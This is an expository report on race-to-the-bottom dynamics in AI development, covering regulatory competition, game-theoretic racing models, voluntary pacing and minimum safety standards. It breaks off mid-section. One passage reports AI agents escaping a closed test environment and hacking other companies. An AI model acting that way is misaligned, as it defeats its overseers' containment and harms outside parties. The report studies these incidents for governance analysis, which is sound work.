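# Races to the bottom in AI safety, under one rulebook and between competing regimes

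## What a race to the bottom is, and where it can happen

Companies that develop advanced AI compete to release the most capable system first, and safety work slows them down. A developer's safety investment is the money, computing power, staff and time it spends on lowering the chance of harm from its system, all of which could have gone into getting ahead. A government can limit the temptation to cut this investment by setting a minimum standard, the lowest level of safety it permits. But governments also compete for the industry, and sometimes for the power they expect from it, and a government that fears losing developers may require less of them. The question is whether safety is lower when the same developers all share one rulebook or when each answers to a different government.

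People who worry about AI safety, whether under one rulebook or between competing regimes, tend to use the phrase "race to the bottom", which is much older than AI. In the late nineteenth century New Jersey and then Delaware relaxed their company law, and other states feared losing incorporations to them. *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability* (Swire, 1996) traces complaints about the resulting decline in standards back to 1904. Justice Louis Brandeis of the US Supreme Court wrote in 1933 that the race was "one not of diligence but of laxity", and the law professor William Cary condemned a "race for the bottom" in 1974. Environmental lawyers made the same argument about states that relax pollution rules to attract factories, and most of the theory came from that dispute.

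### The payoffs

In the traditional story, as Swire retells it, two identical states each hold factories to a standard of seven on a ten-point scale, the level that suits their residents best. One state sees that it could draw factories from the other by dropping to four. This can be modeled as a game with invented numbers. Residents value their air at 6 points under the strict standard and 3 under the lax one. The factories are worth 8 points in total, and they divide evenly if the two standards match and otherwise all go to the laxer state.

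| | State B keeps seven | State B drops to four |
|---|---|---|
| **State A keeps seven** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 6, B gets 11 |
| **State A drops to four** | A gets 11, B gets 6 | A gets 7, B gets 7 |

A player's best response is the choice that serves it best given what the other player does. If B keeps seven, A gets 10 by keeping and 11 by dropping. If B drops, A gets 6 by keeping and 7 by dropping. Dropping is A's best response either way, and since the states are identical, it is also B's, so both drop. Neither can now gain by changing course alone, which makes the outcome a Nash equilibrium, in which every player is making its best response to the others. Yet each state ends up with 7 points instead of 10, because the factories are divided as they were at the start and the air is worse.

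Game theorists call this pattern a prisoner's dilemma. *Facts Are Stubborn Things* (Saleska and Engel, 1998) gives the story behind the name, in which a district attorney questions two suspects separately. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and serve more time than if both had kept silent.

A race to the bottom is a process in which competitors each lower a standard in response to the others, and all end up worse off, judged by their original goals, than if they had kept it. The competitors must be reacting to each other, as in the cycle Radaelli describes in *The Puzzle of Regulatory Competition*, in which one country cuts, the others lose business and skilled workers, and they cut in turn. A process does not qualify just because an outsider dislikes the result.

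When A drops its standard while B keeps seven, A gains 1 point and B loses 4, and A has no reason to count B's loss. Economists call an effect on somebody with no part in the decision an externality. In the table, B loses points because factories move to A. As Saleska and Engel stress, the race would still happen if all the smoke stayed within the state that produces it.

Pollution that crosses a state border is a separate externality from a race to the bottom, though people often confuse the two. Revesz (1997), in *Federalism and Environmental Regulation*, distinguishes them with the example of a state that keeps its own air clean but encourages factories to build tall chimneys near the state line. That state harms its neighbors without competing with them to weaken standards. A limit on cross-border pollution would solve this problem but would do nothing about a race between states whose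 pollution stays within their own borders.

The same distinction applies to AI. In this report, a regime is a jurisdiction, or a group of them, that sets and enforces one set of rules, and cross-border harm is the share of a system's damage that falls outside its developer's home regime. If a developer's accidents would mostly hurt people abroad, its government has a reason to permit too much risk even if no company could move. Low standards in a world with several regimes might therefore come from competition, indifference to people abroad, or both.

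Cross-border harm also decides what kind of good safety is. A public good, in the economist Paul Samuelson's definition, is one that each person can consume without leaving less for anybody else. Oates (2001), in *A Reconsideration of Environmental Federalism*, shows how much depends on its reach. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect wherever it is emitted, so no single place controls its own climate and only a common authority can set a sensible limit. The quality of local drinking water is close to the opposite case, and there Oates would start by letting each place decide. Most pollution falls somewhere between, doing some of its damage at home and some next door. AI harms probably cover the whole range. A faulty system in one country's hospitals hurts that country's patients, whereas a system that helps somebody engineer a dangerous virus puts everyone at risk. (Where members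 can shut outsiders out of a benefit, it is a club good, and the incentives to contribute are different.)

### Low standards without a race

A low standard is very little evidence of a race to the bottom by itself, because it may have been low for decades for reasons unrelated to rivals. Swire points to lobbying as one such reason. A pollution rule costs a few firms a great deal and benefits each person who breathes the air only slightly, so the firms have far more reason to organise. Revesz observes that this kind of political failure would occur even if industry could not relocate.

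Competition can also keep a standard from rising without lowering it, which is a borderline case of a race to the bottom. Early in the twentieth century, the industrial states of the American North were slow to restrict child labour because they feared that factories would move to the South, where it was still legal. A researcher who looked only for falling standards would have missed this effect. The remedy was a federal minimum, as is usually proposed for races to the bottom, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1941.

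Standards may also differ because people want different things. Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, asked how a town could find out how much its residents wanted to spend on schools, beaches or police, when each resident has a reason to understate the amount and enjoy the service at others' expense. Tiebout's answer was that people reveal their preferences by moving. Families who care about schools settle where schools are good, golfers settle near the municipal course, and each town ends up with residents who like its mix of taxes and services. This process, called Tiebout sorting, produces high standards in some places and low standards in others without a race to the bottom.

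The result depends on strong assumptions. People must be able to move freely, know what every town offers, and have many towns to choose from. Their jobs must not limit where they live (Tiebout assumes everyone lives on dividends), and one town's services must not affect other towns. The last assumption matters most for AI. Two regimes' rules can differ harmlessly if the regimes differ only in how much risk their own citizens will accept from a chatbot. But if one regime's rules put the other's citizens at risk, those citizens face a risk they didn't choose and can't escape by moving.

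Deregulation that leaves everyone better off is the hardest case to distinguish from a race to the bottom. Cary thought that competition for company charters favoured managers over shareholders. Ralph Winter, another law professor and later a judge, agreed that the competition loosened the rules but thought the looser rules were better, because a state whose law harmed shareholders would raise its companies' cost of capital. Swire suggests asking whether competition made the rules laxer or stricter, and then whether the result was desirable. A race to laxity is a race to the bottom only if the result was undesirable.

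One change to the table shows the difference. Suppose that lower standards bring in new factories instead of moving existing ones, so that two lax states each have factories worth 8 points. Both states have cut their standards in response to each other, and both are better off, with 11 points instead of the 10 they started with.

Revesz thinks this more optimistic account deserves the benefit of the doubt. He asks why, if competition among sellers of ordinary goods is desirable, competition among states selling the right to locate a factory should be any worse. A model that Oates and Robert Schwab published in 1988 gives this view formal support. In the model, jurisdictions compete for mobile capital by setting a tax on it and a limit on pollution. A looser limit attracts capital, which raises wages, but the added pollution hurts residents. Each jurisdiction tightens its limit until cleaning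 the air further would cost residents more in wages than they would pay for it, and it taxes capital only enough to cover the public services that capital uses. Because all the effects of a jurisdiction's choice fall on its own residents, the best choice for each jurisdiction is also the best for the country.

Much of this result depends on what the model leaves out. Its jurisdictions are too small to affect the national market for capital and do not act strategically toward their neighbours, so, as Swire complains, it cannot produce a prisoner's dilemma. Small changes to the model also undo the result. If a state must tax capital to pay for its schools, every extra factory brings in revenue, and the state will accept too much pollution to get it. If it subsidises factories instead, Revesz notes, its standards will be too strict. Levinson (2003), in *Environmental Regulatory Competition*,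 grants that competition between local governments can be efficient in theory but finds the long list of necessary conditions improbable in practice, and Oates calls the theory inconclusive. That seems right, and it probably understates the problem for AI, because the few governments that host the few leading developers are very different from many small jurisdictions that ignore one another.

### Who does the choosing

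The two cases in the opening question have different players. Under a common rulebook, one set of safety rules applies to every developer in the race, and the developers are the players. Each chooses how much to invest in safety, at or above the shared minimum. The minimum affects their choices only if they would otherwise have invested less. The table also applies to this case, with developers in place of states and customers in place of factories.

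When regimes compete, governments first set their minimum standards, each considering what the others will do. This is regulatory competition. Developers then decide how much to invest in safety. They may also move or relabel an activity so that a laxer rule applies, which is called regulatory arbitrage. A government that expects arbitrage will account for it when setting its minimum.

Developers still race each other when regimes compete, so their carelessness doesn't prove that governments have been undercutting each other. They might have been just as careless under one weak rulebook. The comparison has to isolate what competition between governments adds, which depends on factors that a numerical model can vary, such as how easily developers move and how much of the harm crosses borders.

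Revesz also questions how much a "common" rulebook would have to cover. One state might have lax pollution rules and strict worker-safety rules, and another the reverse, balanced so that no firm wants to move. If a federal law then imposes strict pollution rules on both, the first state becomes the more expensive place to do business and would naturally respond by relaxing its worker-safety rules. Revesz concludes that a race, if there is one, will continue until every rule and every tax is federal. That goes too far, because a shared minimum on the most dangerous activity may be worth having even if some competition shifts elsewhere. But regimes that agreed on AI safety tests could still compete over liability law or subsidies.

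### Two conditions

*Regulatory Races* (Carruthers and Lamoreaux 2016) gives two testable conditions for a regulatory race. Firms must move across borders in response to differences in the costs and benefits of regulation, and governments must shape their rules to influence that movement. A government that lowers its standard gains nothing if firms don't move in response, and firms may move even when no government is competing for them.

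The survey grew out of a 2008 conference that Lamoreaux recalls in *Antitrust Regulation*. Barney Frank, then a senior congressman, described how effectively businesses fought proposed rules by claiming that the costs would force them to leave. Lamoreaux asked whether Congress could assess such threats, and Frank replied that legislators needed scholars' help with this. Carruthers and Lamoreaux then reviewed the research on labour regulation, environmental protection, corporate governance, and banking and finance, and found that the two conditions hold together only in rare circumstances. Much more often, political pressures inside each jurisdiction produce a varied pattern that resembles Tiebout sorting. Even the most cited example, New Jersey's bid for company charters from 1889, turned out to be overstated.

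Where rules did converge, governments had usually harmonised them deliberately or copied one another. In *The Race to the Middle*, Magnuson (2020) explains why American states might copy each other's rules. A rule already in force elsewhere has a track record, companies know how to comply with it, and Congress is less likely to override a state whose rules resemble those of other states. Two governments with the same weak rule may therefore have copied it from the same place rather than weakened their rules to compete.

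For polluting factories, banks and AI developers alike, the test is whether firms moved because of the rules and whether governments set the rules with those moves in mind. Governments can do this even when firms don't move. Engel (1997), in *State Environmental Standard-Setting*, surveyed state environmental regulators and found that many states relaxed their standards to attract or keep industry, although studies of where firms locate found that environmental standards mattered little. In terms of the table, the factories stay put, worth 4 points to each state, and a state that lowers its standard falls from 10 to 7 without attracting any factories in return. It lowers the standard anyway because its officials believe the factories would otherwise leave. Engel counts this as a race to the bottom, though it meets only one of Carruthers and Lamoreaux's two conditions. The effect on residents'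 air is the same whether or not the factories would really have left, and a company can win a weaker rule by threatening to leave if officials believe it.

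## Why developers under the same rules cut safety

When all developers are under the same rules, none can get those rules weakened by threatening to leave, but they can still cut safety to get ahead of each other. Later theories of how this happens build on or contradict a simple model of a race that only one team can win.

### A race with one winner

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams competing to build the first advanced AI. Each team has a numerical capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level finishes first, so a weaker team can beat a stronger one by taking fewer precautions.

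After that, only the winner's precautions matter. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working as intended and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity, which measures how much worse it finds a rival's success than its own. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

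Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by 0.3. Both have an enmity of 0.6, so each values its own success at 1 and the other's at 0.4. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.7 and the laggard accepts defeat, the laggard has a 70 percent chance of an outcome worth 0.4, for an expected value of 0.28. To win, the laggard has to make up the 0.3 gap by setting its own safety level just under 0.4, which gives it an expected value of almost 0.4. It therefore undercuts the leader, and the leader has to cut its own safety to stay ahead.

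The cutting stops once the leader's safety level falls to 0.5. The laggard then gets 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 by accepting defeat. To win, it would have to go just below a safety level of 0.2, which is worth no more. In general, if the leader is ahead by d, has safety level s, and faces a rival with enmity e, the laggard gets s − d by undercutting and s(1 − e) by accepting defeat. The laggard does better by undercutting whenever s is greater than d/e. The highest safety level the leader can keep without being undercut is therefore d/e, or complete safety if d/e is 1 or more. With a lead of 0.3, this maximum is 0.5 at an enmity of 0.6 and 0.3 at an enmity of 1.

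The leader wins in both cases, but the threat of being overtaken leads it to cut safety. At an enmity of 0.6, the result is a race to the bottom in the strict sense, because both teams do worse by their own standards than if the leader could take every precaution and still win. The leader gets 0.5 instead of 1, and the laggard gets 0.2 instead of 0.4. At an enmity of 1, the laggard gets nothing either way, so it has no reason to want a safer race.

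Armstrong and colleagues then vary what the teams know. They draw each team's capability at random from a range that starts at 0. The wider the range, the less a team gains by cutting safety, since a small cut is less likely to change who wins. In the first case, nobody knows any capabilities, including their own, and all n teams choose the same safety level. A small cut from that level slightly raises a team's chance of winning, but it also slightly raises the chance of disaster in the one race in n that the team would have won anyway. These effects balance at a safety level of μ/(en), where μ is the top of the range. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams skimp on safety and strong ones are careful, so a disaster is likely only when even the best team is weak. If every team knows all the capabilities, the d/e rule applies.

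The probabilities of disaster below follow from their formulas when capabilities range from 0 to 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Ignorance of capabilities is safest in every row, because a team that cannot tell whether it is in a close race has less reason to take risks. Enmity raises the risk, and extra teams usually do too. When every team knows every team's capability, only the gap between the best two matters, and that gap tends to be smaller with more teams. More information usually means more risk, but if capability matters little and enmity is low, full information is safer than private information, where each team knows only its own capability. Under private information, extra teams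 can reduce the risk if the range of capabilities is wide enough, because the best of many teams is rarely weak.

Armstrong and colleagues defended the case of total ignorance by arguing that researchers in 2013 knew their resources but had little idea how hard AI would be to build. That argument is much weaker for developers who release models every few months and can test each other's models. The case with full information now looks closest to reality, at least for released models.

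### Whether more developers make it worse

In that model, a team gives up nothing for safety except its place in the race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead gives each firm a limited budget to divide between speed and safety. The firms are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of building it first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. If more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts more of them into speed, so AGI tends to arrive sooner and is more dangerous when it does.

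A year earlier, Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about numbers. In its model, each player decides how tightly to restrict its own technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger and so more likely to win a prize, but beyond some unknown point they set off a catastrophe that destroys everyone. The danger depends only on the loosest restrictions any player chooses. A player that is more careful than its loosest rival lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer, so it loosens its restrictions too.

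In Polborn's model, all the players end up equally reckless, even if some fear a catastrophe far more than others. The player who most wants to win determines how much restraint is possible. Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the Manhattan Project, recalled thinking it better to accept Nazi slavery than to run any chance of ending mankind. One player with Compton's scruples makes no difference in the model if a rival lacks them.

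Suppose that winning is worth a tenth of what a player would lose in a catastrophe, and that doubling a player's strength multiplies its odds against a rival by eight. In the safest equilibrium, the chance of catastrophe is then 6.7 percent with two players and 6.1 percent with three. Complete recklessness is also always an equilibrium, because nobody gains by being the only careful player. If the prize stays the same but the contest is so decisive that a 1 percent advantage in strength raises a player's odds by about a third, the risk with two players is 42 percent.

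Two competitors are the worst case here, provided neither values winning more than survival. With many rivals, a competitor that slightly loosens its restrictions is less likely to change who wins, but it would lose just as much in a catastrophe.

The two models differ on the effect of the number of competitors partly because they describe different choices. In the 2025 model, restraint uses no resources, and a player that goes further than the rest faces all the extra risk. In the 2026 model, firms divide scarce resources, and splitting the industry among more firms changes how each firm does so.

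How the dangers from separate developers combine also matters. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable, while safety research stays at 5 percent. In the main version, each lab contributes an equal part of the industry's total hazard, so each new lab reduces the part that any one of them controls. Two labs put 11 percent of their computing power into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe is 53 percent. Three labs put in 50 percent, and the probability rises to 75 percent. Four labs put in 95 percent, the most they can, and it reaches 81 percent.

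Gan then gives each lab its own fixed hazard, regardless of how many other labs there are. The prize now gives each lab the strongest incentive to rush when there are three labs, and beyond that labs may slow down as others join. Total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, up to five labs, because each new lab is another possible source of catastrophe. In Polborn's model, an extra lab adds risk only if it is the most reckless.

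So whether a crowded industry is more dangerous depends a good deal on the kind of danger. The risks of accidents at separate labs presumably add up. If the danger begins when anyone crosses a capability threshold, Polborn's assumption is closer to the truth, and breaking up a two-company race might even help. Neither model is strong enough evidence to settle competition policy.

### Racing for a prize worth less than nothing

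Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the market is below a critical size. Firms keep racing above that size, even though achieving AGI then has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains in an account of the work by the University of Chicago's policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

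An example with invented numbers shows how this can be rational. Suppose a firm's rivals will race whatever it does, and their race carries a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe in which the firm would lose 100. The expected value of staying out is −20. Joining raises the chance of catastrophe to 22 percent but also brings an expected gain of 8, so its expected value is −14. The firm therefore joins, although it would much prefer that nobody raced, an outcome worth 0.

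*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result by a different method, treating deployment as an investment that a firm can make now or later. Under conditions it calls the "suicide region", firms deploy as fast as possible despite an expected loss. This contradicts the belief, carried over from nuclear deterrence, that competitors will restrain themselves if the shared catastrophe is bad enough. Even a large catastrophe deters a firm only if the firm can make it less likely by holding back.

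More resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical size. When there are few firms, extra resources can lower the risk by letting each firm work on safety as well as speed. Restricting computing power could therefore backfire in a concentrated industry.

A firm in this kind of race has a selfish reason to ask for regulation. Some heads of AI companies have called for stricter rules while spending billions on development. Bueno de Mesquita, quoted by UChicago Harris, offers a more charitable explanation than hypocrisy or public relations, which is that shared constraints relieve the pressure on each firm to sacrifice safety to keep up. A wish to burden smaller competitors would also fit the behaviour, and we cannot tell from the model which motive a particular company has.

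A company might also slow down first, without waiting for a rule. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a firm that can convincingly commit to a slower and safer course should lead its competitors to slow down too, and all of them may benefit. Gan's numbers are less encouraging. When one of three labs cuts its capability research almost to zero, the other two reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction that would follow if all three made the same cut.

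Each lab in this calculation has two reasons to go too fast. It counts only its own third of the hazard that its speed adds, and a head start lets it take the prize from another lab. Gan measures the effect by the cut in cumulative hazard that a lab would require in return for one more month of delay. Cumulative hazard is the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period. A racing lab would require a cut of 0.083, while three labs choosing a single pace together would require 0.0025.

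These results come from one scenario. The 75 percent is from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan adjusted the strength of the contest until labs chose the 50 percent research share that the same scenario assumes. If racing carries a 25 percent risk instead, a racing lab demands a cut of only 0.017 for a month's delay, which is still about seven times what the labs would demand jointly.

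### Whether rivals can hold back on their own

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes each company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that would make a slowdown possible, but they did not ask for an immediate one.

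The same month, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, and that developers might have to pace AI so that society had time to adapt. In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough and that companies had to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that within nine hours on September 12, the four biggest AI labs all endorsed a slower pace.

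A company that slows down is investing time in safety. The September appeals prompted two economists to ask whether companies that care only about profit would ever do this without a regulator. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, slower than a firm at full speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the level that safety knowledge can handle. Above that level, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits, and the risk can grow as the more advanced firm moves further above it.

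In this model, racing means always going at full speed. Pacing means that a firm in the lead may stop and let its rival catch up, after which both advance only as fast as safety does. But if capabilities are already too far ahead of safety, firms would lose too much by waiting, and even those following the pacing strategy keep racing.

Which strategy can last depends on the hazard rate, which Fudenberg and Koh average over the course of a race to get a single number. In one of their examples, safety advances at half of full speed, and a firm's own progress raises its profits twice as fast as equal progress by its rival lowers them. If both firms race instead of pacing, each gains 1 in profit growth from its own extra speed and loses 0.5 from its rival's, for a net gain of 0.5. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up the full 1. The values 0.5 and 1 divide the possible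 hazard rates into three ranges.

- Below 0.5, firms race. Racing together is worth more to them than pacing together, even allowing for the chance of disaster.
- Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing can last. Each firm would be better off if both paced, but a firm that expects its rival to race will race too.
- Above 1, pacing can last and constant racing can't. A firm in the lead would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never did.

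(In general the boundaries are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where g is the speed of safety progress, α is the gain from a firm's own capability and β is the loss from its rival's.)

The middle range differs from the prisoner's dilemma of the two states and their factories because slowing down is the better choice if the rival does too. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a hazard of 0.9 and a leader with a small advantage. If the leader slows down and the rival then follows, both stay safe permanently. If the rival keeps racing, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing straight away, a small difference but enough to make it race.

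Expectations therefore matter a great deal in the middle range, and a joint declaration like September's might help by giving each firm a reason to expect restraint from the others. It would do nothing in the lowest range, where firms race because each thinks the risk is worth taking. By the firms' own standards, that is not a race to the bottom. But the firms in the model count only their own lost profits in a disaster, so everyone else might want them to slow down long before they would choose to.

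In Gan's model, a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold, because each lab would gain by breaking it. The two models disagree mainly because Gan's labs choose a research share once and keep it, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch each other and respond. A firm that expects its rival to race forever after any breach has a reason to keep its promise. Gan's assumption is less realistic for companies that revise their plans constantly, though it may describe the final stretch of a race, when there is no time left to respond. Six AI and chip companies signed the developers' main joint commitment so far, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on September 29, 2026. The accord does not test whether a pledge on speed would hold because, as Gan points out, it commits the companies to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed.

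Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain, partly because a firm that stays within safe limits then falls behind more slowly. Patience also helps because the worst risks of a race come late. Secrecy makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between when a firm develops a model internally and when its rival can see it. During the delay, a firm can go at full speed while appearing to pace, and by the time its rival responds, the rival can never catch up. In the middle range, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough, at least when the hazard never rises above the upper boundary. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, follow their internal research.

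This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that more information increased the danger. In their model, the teams choose only once, before the race ends. A team that knows its rival's position knows how much safety it has to give up to win, and nobody can punish it afterwards. When the race goes on for years, firms can use the same knowledge to detect cheating and respond to it. Both effects could occur in a single race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reports that verifying research slows the race during development but makes it less stable near the end, when one competitor may be about to break away.

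Gan considers an extreme case in which every lab immediately publishes all its findings about capabilities. No lab could get ahead, and each would speed up everyone's progress along with its own, so labs would slow to the pace they would have chosen jointly. In practice, labs publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. The case is therefore better as an explanation of why leads matter than as a policy to adopt.

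### What people did in a simulated race

All of these results depend on companies calculating as the theory assumes. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people actually behave by analysing the choices of 338 participants who played in pairs. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a one-in-five chance of being the last.

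Each Unsafe choice raised a player's risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The setback could happen if that player won or tied. The researchers preregistered two main predictions. They expected players facing a 90 percent maximum to choose Unsafe less often than players facing 60 percent, and they expected players' general attitude to risk, measured separately, to predict their choices.

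Contrary to both predictions, players in the 60 and 90 percent groups behaved almost identically, and attitude to risk did not significantly predict players' choices. Unsafe choices were common even when the maximum was 90 percent.

The clearest other pattern Fernández Domingos and Han found was that players responded to each other. If a player was level with an opponent and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were nearly twice as high when the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. Players who began with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

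The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After both players in a pair chose Safe, players who were further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but the result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). After a player chose Unsafe while their opponent chose Safe, the estimated effect of being further behind was slightly in the opposite direction. The researchers looked for these patterns after their predictions failed, so a new experiment should test them before anyone relies on them.

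Every pair competed under the same rules, so the experiment had no comparison group without a race and also cannot show that competition made people less careful. The setback hit only the player who had taken the risk, whereas the models above concern disasters that everyone shares. Players' response to an opponent's last move is the result that best fits the theory. It is what one would expect if people will hold back while others do, which Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy also requires.

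### Promises that depend on rivals

Companies have written such conditions into their own safety policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed and to announce the adjustment. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic justified this by reasoning that it would then add little to the risk.

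The firm in the invented example above reasoned this way when it joined a race worth −14 because staying out was worth −20. This reasoning may be correct for each company separately and still leave all of them worse off. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, however, the same clause could help, because a rival has a reason to be careful if it knows that its carelessness will lead everyone else to abandon restraint.

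The clause can deter a rival only if the rival prefers mutual restraint to a race and each company can see what the other is doing. A company that judges its rivals by their public releases could miss a breach for months, or mistake an ordinary release for a breach and relax its own safeguards in response. A minimum standard or legal liability would make each company's restraint depend less on guesses about its rivals.

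## What a shared minimum standard changes

A minimum standard protects careful developers by limiting what their rivals can do. In the two-team example from *Racing to the Precipice*, the leader is ahead by 0.3, both teams have an enmity of 0.6, and the leader can't raise its safety level above 0.5 without tempting the laggard to overtake it. If a common rulebook requires both teams to keep a safety level of at least 0.4, the leader wins with any level below 0.7, because the laggard can't cut safety enough to overtake it. By choosing a level just under 0.7, the leader raises its own expected value from 0.5 to almost 0.7 and the laggard's from 0.2 to almost 0.28.

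This minimum is lower than the 0.5 the leader chose without a rule, but it still changes the race because it binds the laggard, which could previously threaten to drop to just under 0.2. A minimum of 0.2 or less would change nothing. So a regulator can't tell whether a standard matters just by checking whether the leading company already exceeds it.

### Who the rule covers and what it measures

The rule has to cover every developer in the race. Suppose it requires a safety level of at least 0.6, but only from the leader. The laggard can then win by setting its own level just below 0.3. Winning that way is worth almost 0.3 to it, while accepting defeat is worth 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. So it overtakes, and the winner's safety level is just under 0.3, when it would have been 0.5 without a rule. A rule for the leader alone improves on no rule only if it sets the minimum above 0.8, because the laggard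 can then win with a level above 0.5. The laggard might be a foreign company, or a domestic one too small for the rule to cover.

A shared standard doesn't constrain a developer that can break it unnoticed, so someone has to check for breaches. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models regulators who have their own interests. In the model, checking developers costs a regulator money, while its funding depends only on whether people use AI, so it always does better by skimping on checks. Heavier fines for developers don't change this, and they deter nobody if the regulator never checks. One remedy in the model is for users to avoid AI products when the regulator has a bad reputation. The regulator's funding then depends on how well it checks, and developers become more careful, provided that checking isn't too expensive.

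Even a well-enforced rule covers only what an inspector can measure, and developers still compete on everything else. Suppose a company has three safety engineers testing models before release and three monitoring how its staff use them. A new rule requires enough testing to occupy five engineers. The company could hire two more, but if it is in a race, it may prefer to move two from monitoring. Testing improves, monitoring drops to one engineer, and the official figures show only the improvement. Revesz expected states to behave this way when a federal law covered pollution but not worker safety.

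In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) simulate a minimum safety standard for developers who also choose how much to spend on performance, which the standard doesn't cover. If working on safety and performance together costs more than the sum of working on each alone, the minimum tends to crowd out spending on performance. If it costs less, developers invest in both and exceed the minimum.

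They suggest that their results may apply to other pairs of attributes. If so, unmeasured safety work suffers most when it needs the same people and computers as measured work. It could benefit if, for example, the tests a rule requires also produce monitoring tools.

### When a race needs a rule

Some races would be safe without a minimum standard. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers who copy whichever strategy is earning more. Careless developers work faster than careful ones but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. In a short race, where the final prize is worth far more than anything earned along the way, the outcome depends on how large that risk is and how much speed carelessness adds.

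Suppose carelessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast but carries a 60 percent risk of a setback. Payoffs are fractions of the prize, adjusted for how soon it arrives. Two careful developers expect 0.5 each. A careless developer facing a careful one expects 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 and leaves its rival with nothing. If both are careless, they expect 0.3 each. Each developer therefore does better by being careless, whatever its rival does, even though both would be better off if both were careful.

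With this gain in speed, a rule helps when the risk is between 33 and 78 percent. Below 33 percent, two careless developers do better than two careful ones, so a rule would leave them worse off. Above 78 percent, carelessness fails so often that developers learn to avoid it without a rule. In general, if carelessness makes developers s times as fast, the boundaries are 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s). The upper boundary rises when more developers compete, because it is more likely that at least one of them will be careless and win.

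In a long race, earnings along the way matter more than the distant prize, and careful behavior usually spreads without intervention. Developers may even be more careful than is good for them as a group, in which case Han and colleagues recommend encouraging risk-taking.

The 33 percent boundary is a poor guide for policy because the model measures welfare by the average payoff to developers. Han and colleagues also consider setbacks that hurt every developer, which leave the boundaries for short races unchanged, but they don't count harm to people outside the race. If a 20 percent risk of disaster fell mainly on the public, a rule could be well worth having even though it made every developer poorer. We also couldn't rely on developers to avoid very high risks, since they do so in the model only because they suffer the losses themselves.

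### Releasing too early or too late

Developers can also take risks by releasing a system before they know whether it is safe. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release a system in the first of two periods, or test it first and release it in the second. An unsafe system causes a catastrophe on release, and the firm then pays for part of the harm and withdraws the system. A safe system earns 1 per period if it has the market to itself. A firm that releases a safe system first keeps more than half the market after the other firm enters.

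If one firm's system turns out to be unsafe, the other's probably is too, because AI developers use similar methods and often build on the same few models.

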